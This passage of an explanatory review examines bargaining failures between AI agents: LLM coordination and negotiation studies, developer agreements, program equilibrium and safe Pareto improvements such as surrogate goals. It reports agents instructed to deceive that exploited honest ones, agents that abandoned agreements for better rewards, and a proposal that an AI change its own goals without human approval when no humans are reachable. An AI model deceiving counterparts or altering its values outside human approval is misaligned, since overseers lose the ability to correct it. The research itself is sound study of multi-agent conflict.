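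Coordination improved substantially when Aharon and colleagues pooled only models from one family. When trying to coordinate on the Nottingham questions, Llama models scored 2.50 among themselves, compared with 2.18 for people and 2.14 for Qwen models. Aharon and colleagues still describe people as better on that set overall. The results give some support to DiGiovanni's expectation that AIs will form clusters of similar reasoners.

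Aharon and colleagues varied how long two OpenAI models reasoned before answering. Longer reasoning didn't help, and it sometimes made coordination worse. The larger model often produced an elaborate argument and then chose the first option on the list, even though the researchers had shuffled the lists. Telling the models to answer as a person from the relevant city raised their performance to the human level or above on both sets. So the models had learned a good deal about human focal points but didn't use it by default, and more reasoning time won't necessarily fix that.

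Copies of one model can also develop a convention when no option stands out at first. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) repeatedly paired agents from a population of 24. Each agent named one of ten letters, gained points for matching its partner, lost points otherwise, and remembered only its last five interactions. With three of the four models tested, everyone was using the same letter by about the fifteenth round. The letters that usually won differed between models, so populations of different models could each agree internally and still fail to coordinate with each other. Here too, flexible agents gave way to rigid ones, since a large enough minority that never changed its letter could convert everyone else.

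The players in these tests had no stake in which answer they agreed on. Aharon and colleagues added some conflict with the Bargaining Table, a game in which two players look at a board with discs of different values and independently assign each disc to themselves or the other player. If they agree on a disc, the player it is assigned to gets its value. If they don't, both lose 20% of its value. One natural solution is to give each disc to the nearer player.

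The researchers matched OpenAI's models against recorded human choices. Two people together earned about 51 points, while a model and a person together earned about 61. Two players who each claimed everything would have lost about 42 points between them. Replacing the smaller model with the larger one raised the human player's average from 18.8 to 32.0, while the model's own average stayed at about 28.5. These results are encouraging, but the game's board offers a strong visual cue that a wage dispute or a treaty may not have.

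### Fair shares and aggressive claims

There is some evidence that models from different developers have different standards for an acceptable offer. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) compared four models in the Ultimatum Game. All except DeepSeek's settled for significantly less than people do, and the GPT model accepted an offer of $1 in all 100 runs. But a research summary in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) reports that language models generally reject low offers unless the prompt tells them to be purely rational maximisers, and that how closely they resemble people depends on the model and the prompt. Predicting what an agent will accept therefore requires knowing its instructions as well as its developer.

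*Sharing the Road* (Zhou, Chen and Li, 2026) varied those instructions directly. One small model, Google's Gemma 3 12B, played both sides of a negotiation over road space, with one agent representing autonomous vehicles and the other human drivers. Each agent claimed a share, and they had a deal as soon as their claims totalled no more than 100%, with a limit of five rounds. The 1,080 trials varied the traffic, the agents' aims and whether the agents received background knowledge about traffic flow and safety.

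With that knowledge, two aggressive agents agreed in 31.85% of trials and two fair ones in 99.26%. Fairness alone can't be credited for the difference, because the prompt for fair agents also described them as "generally less aggressive in bargaining". Both agents were also the same model, so they had little reason to hold different ideas of fairness. They also lost fairly little by failing to agree, since the road was then split in proportion to traffic, with a discount of about a third for the delay.

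The results with one fair agent are more relevant to normative disagreement. When only the human drivers' agent was fair, the pair agreed in 70.37% of trials without the traffic knowledge and in 54.81% with it. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the knowledge gave the fair agent reasons to claim more. The agent cited drivers' variable reaction times and need for larger safety buffers. An agent, like a person, can sincerely aim at a fair division and still find that the relevant facts favour its own side.

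When the two kinds of traffic were equally dense, which made an even split the obvious focal point, aggressive agents agreed in only one of fifteen trials, compared with 35% of the trials with unequal traffic. Fifteen trials is a small sample, but the result suggests that a focal point is of limited use to agents instructed to get as much as possible.

### No deal, or a bad deal?

Three other studies used richer negotiations. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026), two agents bought materials from a shared stock for private projects. They could exchange messages before ordering, and if their combined orders exceeded the stock, both got nothing for that round. In *From Chats to Markets* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2026), buyers and sellers negotiated prices and other terms in 160 simulated commercial tasks. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar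 and colleagues, 2026) studied the sale of a car with ten terms to settle.

| Study | Who negotiated | Failure to agree | Quality of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Gemma with itself | 0.7% of trials (both fair) to 68% (both aggressive) | Two fair agents used nearly all the road in 73% of trials |
| Yao and colleagues | Claude, GPT and Qwen models in every pairing | Orders exceeded the stock in 15.7% of rounds | 57–98% of the best joint reward, depending on the pair and the degree of conflict |
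| Liu and colleagues | Each of five models, normally with itself | 0.6–8.2% of negotiations timed out | Deals achieved 57–67% of the possible joint gain |
| Cosentino and colleagues | Qwen with itself | 12–22% of trials | Buyers got 65–73% of their ideal gain, sellers 40–45% |

Of these four, only Yao and colleagues systematically paired models from different developers. Aharon and colleagues compared answers across developers, but those models never interacted. Yao and colleagues' results are nearly the opposite of what the reinforcement learning experiments would suggest. In the games with the most conflict, Claude 4.5 Sonnet exceeded the stock in 30.0% of rounds with a copy of itself and GPT-5 mini did so in 22.7%, but the two did so in only 10.6% when playing each other. GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash also did better with each other than with their own copies, while Claude and Qwen did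 about as well as two Claudes.

Yao and colleagues think that differences in behaviour may help when goals conflict. The advantage of pairing Claude with GPT-5 mini was mainly that they avoided collisions. They found the best joint plan slightly less often than two copies of GPT-5 mini did. None of the agents had a fixed fairness rule, and all of them could message each other. When the researchers removed the messages in a test with same-model pairs, about four in five of the high-conflict rounds failed. The experiment is good evidence that agents from different developers needn't come into conflict, but it didn't test agents trained to insist on different divisions. It also included no flagship models.

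Many of the collisions had little to do with fairness. In 41.7% of them, a language model judge found that an agent had abandoned an agreement. Some agents proposed a division and then worked out their orders from scratch, as if they had forgotten it. Others broke the deal when they noticed a more rewarding option, which is closer to Fearon's commitment problem.

To test how much private information mattered, Yao and colleagues also showed GPT-5 mini and Qwen each other's projects from the start. Collisions fell from 12.3% to 8.1% of rounds, so hidden information explains some of the failures between these two models, but apparently not most of them.

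Agents that do agree often settle on a simple focal point and miss a better deal. Yao and colleagues found that both agents ordered equal amounts of a shared material in 12.5% of rounds, and in almost half of those rounds they could have achieved a better result. Taking turns getting the larger reward would have been a natural alternative when their interests conflicted, but the agents did so throughout a four-round game only 2.2% of the time.

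The opening price played a similar role in the car sales. Cosentino and colleagues found that it predicted the final price well, while the weight that the buyer or seller placed on price hardly mattered. When the researchers told only the seller what the buyer cared about, the seller usually accommodated those wishes without getting much in return. Buyers did better, sellers did worse, and the share of negotiations without a deal rose from 13% to 22%.

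Liu and colleagues found that no model made deals that were both nearly efficient and reasonably equal more than 8.9% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came close to the maximum joint gain most often, in 21.2% of its deals, but many of those were lopsided. Negotiations break down less often when an agent accepts a poor share, so today's low breakdown rates may partly reflect how easily these models give way. Companies that use them to negotiate will want tougher agents, and the road-sharing trials suggest that toughness on both sides could make failures much more common.

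## What could prevent these failures or limit their cost?

Whether a tough negotiating agent causes trouble depends partly on the agents other companies have built. So companies could agree in advance on how their agents should bargain, or make the agents transparent enough to work out terms among themselves. Some researchers instead accept that talks will sometimes fail and look for ways to make the failures less destructive.

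### Agreements between developers

Stefan Torges argues in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* (2021) that developers are better placed than their systems to solve this problem. If two systems with different rules for choosing a deal tried to negotiate over which rule to use, they would face the same kind of bargaining problem again, because each rule favours one of them.

Developers have an advantage in choosing a fairness rule well before deployment, because they can't easily tell which rule will favour them. They can see that a destructive conflict would be bad for everyone, so their choice is more like choosing which side of the road to drive on, where agreeing matters more than which option is chosen. Torges also expects people to care more about avoiding a catastrophe than about winning a slightly larger share, and thinks AI systems are less likely to have that bias.

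Developers probably couldn't agree on a decision rule and install it using current machine learning, because a trained system may represent its rule only implicitly. They would have to agree on things that shape the rule, such as training rewards and environments. Torges's other examples include a welfare function for the systems to maximise jointly, with a policy for identifying and punishing defections, and common instructions for the people who approve or reject an agent's behaviour during training. The systems might not need identical rules, since Stastny and colleagues' norm-adaptive agents could coordinate in the concert game if they had one rule in common.

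Any such package will suit some developers better than others, and once they can foresee who gains, they are in a version of the concert game themselves. If one developer visibly commits first, the other does best to follow. In a close race, though, each may lock in its choice before seeing the other's. If they release new versions repeatedly, each also has a reason to hold out for better terms. Torges thinks agreement is close to guaranteed only if one developer is clearly ahead, and that developer might dominate anyway. The argument from ignorance also weakens as deployment approaches, because a developer that can run its system against a rival's will learn which norms favor it.

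Developers could end up with compatible systems without knowing about the problem, for example by fixing failures in earlier releases or by all using the same third-party bargaining module. Torges suggests tournaments between different companies' systems, which would expose clashes before deployment. Regulators could also require developers to test each new system against existing ones. Later developers would then adapt their systems to the first, which might intensify the race to be first.

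A more drastic option is for rivals to build one system together, which would remove the need for their systems to bargain. Torges finds this preferable in principle but doubts it will happen often, because merging two organisations is expensive. Countries have pooled their efforts on particle physics and the International Space Station, but mainly to share costs or expertise. Torges knows of no case in which rivals merged their projects just to solve a coordination problem. Rivals usually agree on a technical standard instead.

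### Letting agents read each other's code

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players can both cooperate if each submits a program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. Preston McAfee described such a program in 1984. Suppose mutual cooperation gives each player 3 points and mutual defection gives each 1. If one player switches to any other program, the other player's program defects and the switcher gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch. Moshe Tennenholtz analysed stable pairs of programs like this in *Program equilibrium* (2004).

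The same method can stabilise almost any deal that gives each player at least what it could secure alone, but the players still have to agree on one, as Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) point out in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*. In the lopsided concert game, matching programs could support B, S or the coin toss. If player 1 submits the program for B and player 2 submits the program for S, the programs won't match and the players will be no closer to a deal.

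More flexible programs can fail too. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) describes two AI assistants choosing a time for their principals to meet. The first slot gives the principals payoffs of 3 and 1, the second 1 and 3, and the third 1 each. If they don't meet, both get nothing. Each assistant thinks the other's program will probably give way to one that insists on a slot unconditionally, so each insists on its own principal's favourite and the principals never meet.

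Language models can already do some of what transparent bargaining requires. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds in a row with a partner that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini was right 88.0% of the time when the researchers removed comments and informative class names, and 84.2% when they scrambled nearly every name in the code. More capable models have appeared since, so reading short programs is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

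The researchers then had copies of the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. After each of ten rounds, each copy could inspect its opponent's last program and rewrite its own. The researchers told some copies only to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where it helped. The other two types exploited the honest agents, but only moderately. In a simulated population where the more successful types spread, honest agents could persist in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, but the plain payoff maximisers took over in the Coin Game.

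Neither game was a true bargaining problem, so the results don't show whether models that can read each other's code would agree on one of several fair deals. The agents were also much easier to inspect than a neural network, because each agent's entire strategy was a short Python program.

### Making failed talks less destructive

Safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) leave every agent at least as well off, whatever its original strategy was. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), written for CLR, describes the rough idea as making conflict less harmful while committing to bargain as if it were still as harmful as before. One historical precedent is single combat, in which two champions fight in place of their armies.

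The earliest version dealt with threats. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed it in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann introduced the term "surrogate goal" in a 2017 blog post, *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*. An agent adopts a goal it didn't originally have, such as preventing anyone from making a platinum sphere of one exact size. Baumann hoped that threats would then target this new goal instead of the agent's original goals.

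Suppose Bob threatens to destroy Alice's laboratory, which is worth 100 to her, unless she pays him 10. Carrying out the threat would cost Bob 5, and Alice pays 70% of the time. Her expected loss is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 100 = 37, and Bob's expected gain is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 5 = 5.5.

Alice now builds a successor that hates the sphere enough to pay 70% of the time when someone threatens to make one. If making the sphere costs Bob 4.9, the new threat has an expected value of 5.53 for him, slightly more than the old one. By Alice's original standards, her expected loss falls to 7, because nothing she valued is destroyed when the successor refuses to pay. This doesn't require Bob to be nicer or demand less.

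This works only if Bob believes that the successor will give in as often as before. Baumann also points out in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that the two sides may not know how attractive the different threats are. Bob will still threaten the laboratory if the successor cares too little about the sphere, but if it cares too much, Alice has made threats against her more profitable.

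In 2022, Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer generalised the idea to games in which people delegate decisions to representatives and can give them altered goals. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, note that to trust such a change, the other side would need a great deal of insight into how a representative makes decisions. They proposed a method that relies only on promises that others can check afterwards. The players first promise what they will actually do after each possible result of a "token game". They then play that game by writing down moves that have no effect in themselves.

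Their 2026 paper applies this to a version of Chicken in which player 2 can also concede, which gives player 1 a payoff of 8 and player 2 nothing. Player 2 would never choose to concede, because swerving is always better, but the players can use this option in the token game and then share the 8.

| Moves | Payoffs in the original game | Payoffs in the token game |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
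| Player 1 dares, player 2 swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Player 1 swerves, player 2 dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

If player 1 dares and player 2 swerves in the token game, player 2 actually concedes and player 1 gives 3 of the 8 to player 2. If both dare, they use a lottery whose outcome is either a crash or both swerving. Every token payoff is half the original payoff plus 2.5, so the two games have the same strategic structure, and a player's reasons to dare or swerve should still apply. The players can therefore agree to the token game even if each is convinced the other would have swerved in the original.

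Such improvements don't always exist. In ordinary symmetric Chicken, without the option to concede, Sauerberg and Oesterheld had to bring in an outsider. If both players dare in the token game, they pay 24 points to whoever holds a contract they sold beforehand, instead of crashing. This leaves them exactly as badly off as a crash would have, but they gain the price of the contract. If each player dares one time in six, a fair price is two-thirds of a point. The scheme requires that the buyer can't influence the game and that the players can't raise the price by making other commitments before the sale.

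### Keeping the demands but dropping the doomsday device

Agents that can read each other's commitments could use a renegotiation program, which changes only what happens after talks fail. In DiGiovanni's example, two agents are negotiating over the values of a successor AI. One demands a 50% share for its values, and the other demands 80%. The second agent will trigger a doomsday device if it doesn't get that share. The demands add up to 130%, so the device goes off.

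Suppose each agent instead submits a program that makes the same demand but adds a fallback proposal if the other program also renegotiates. Both programs propose that, if talks fail, each side attempt a takeover without using doomsday devices. Because these proposals match, the agents fight without the devices. If either agent had submitted a program that didn't renegotiate, the other's program would have followed its original plan. The agents still disagree about what share is fair and still fight, but the outcome is less terrible for both.

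They could also fail to agree on the fallback. In the territory dispute from the first section, the stronger country might offer to replace the war with a lottery that it wins 60% of the time, while the other insists on a fair coin. If the proposals don't match, the war goes ahead. Researchers call this the SPI selection problem.

DiGiovanni and colleagues propose a partial solution. Each player announces a set of acceptable fallbacks, and if the sets overlap, the players' programs choose an outcome from the overlap. Under certain assumptions, each player expects to do at least as well by using a program that helps guarantee both sides a minimum payoff. Each player's minimum is the lowest payoff it gets in any Pareto-optimal outcome.

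In the lopsided concert game, player 1 gets at least 2 in every Pareto-optimal outcome and player 2 gets at least 1. If the players are heading for a clash that gives them both nothing, player 1 can safely offer any fallback that gives player 2 exactly 1 and itself at least 2. Player 2 can safely offer any fallback that gives player 1 exactly 2 and itself at least 1. Both can therefore offer a fallback with payoffs (2, 1), such as a lottery with equal chances of B, S and a mismatch. Neither offer rewards the other player for being stubborn, because that player could have got the same amount by giving in.

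The guarantee has limits even when it applies. The payoffs of (2, 1) give each player a third less than the coin toss would have, and DiGiovanni and colleagues show that players with some beliefs won't do better than the minimum. In the territory dispute, a country that surrendered completely would get nothing, while war gives the two countries 40 and 20. Both payoffs exceed the guaranteed minimum, so the guarantee doesn't rule out that war. It would rule out a doomsday device that both sides consider worse than surrendering completely.

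The proof assumes that the players know each other's payoffs, choose their programs independently and can read each other's code precisely. They must also be certain that the other side won't punish them for being willing to renegotiate or for adding the safe fallbacks to their sets. DiGiovanni now says the published algorithm needs reworking because it offers the fallback unconditionally, so a counterpart has little to lose by renegotiating more aggressively. Offering the fallback only if the counterpart doesn't do this seems to fix the problem, but he hasn't confirmed this formally.

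### Would agents actually agree to this?

A fallback that makes conflict less destructive could encourage higher demands. An agent that demanded 80% when failure meant doomsday might demand 90% when failure means an ordinary fight. DiGiovanni proposes that an agent accept the fallback only if the other side's demands are the same as they would have been if the agent had refused. Accepting on this condition doesn't weaken the agent's bargaining position.

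Some researchers want a stricter condition, that an agent demand what it would have demanded if it had known beforehand that the other side would refuse to take part. Suppose an agent demands 60% whether or not its counterpart takes part, but would have demanded only 50% if it had known that the counterpart would refuse. It meets the first condition but not the stricter one, because it raised its demand in the expectation that an SPI would make conflict less harmful. That higher demand could cause a worse conflict with someone who doesn't use SPIs. Researchers haven't settled which condition is necessary.

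Both conditions concern what an agent would have done in other circumstances, which may be hard to verify. Surrogate goals might help. If Alice hands all her bargaining to a successor that really hates the sphere, the successor has its own reason not to provoke threats with excessive demands. But she would have to do this before making other commitments. If she fixed her demands first, she would do so knowing that later threats wouldn't harm anything she cared about.

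Oesterheld describes a different problem, which he calls a gap in the justification for SPIs. Even if a surrogate goal is better than Alice's default policy, she may have other options that are better still. If she can rewrite her successor's goals, perhaps she should make it ignore threats altogether. Bob would then have an equally good reason to consider commitments other than his original ones.

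One reply is to look for changes that improve on any commitments the agents might choose, including a commitment to ignore threats. DiGiovanni and colleagues aim to do this with renegotiation, where Alice can choose whatever program she likes best and then add a fallback to it. This seems to answer the objection where their assumptions hold, but it doesn't by itself justify surrogate goals.

The selection problem also remains, since agents may want fallbacks better than the guaranteed minimum. Sauerberg and Oesterheld studied how hard it is to agree on such a fallback in randomly generated two-player games. Letting the players pay each other made token-game improvements much more common and more valuable. But it tended to make choosing among them harder, because payments let one player gain at the other's expense.

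### Keeping the option open

DiGiovanni expects advanced AIs to use SPIs by default, but calls this "arguably not overwhelmingly likely". He mainly worries that AIs or people will rule them out by accident. An AI in a commitment race might bind itself to a crude threat with no provision for renegotiating. Developers might also forbid an AI to change its values without human approval, which is a sensible precaution against misalignment. But if a war killed everyone who could give approval, the AI could no longer adopt a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni suggests letting the AI adopt surrogate goals without approval when it can't reach any humans.

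CLR plans to test whether current models endorse commitments that would rule out SPIs, overlook SPIs where they would clearly help, or misunderstand them even when given an explanation. The tests will start with conversations and move on to negotiations between agents that delegate to other agents. CLR's researchers have the informal impression that current models are mostly poor at reasoning about SPIs. They also want to see whether simple measures, such as giving a model good material about SPIs, improve its behaviour.

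DiGiovanni thinks clear failures may appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts, and he is unsure how much today's models can reveal about future ones. CLR therefore wants AI companies to keep SPIs possible where this is cheap, but doesn't plan to ask them for expensive changes to training while researchers work out when agents would choose to use SPIs.
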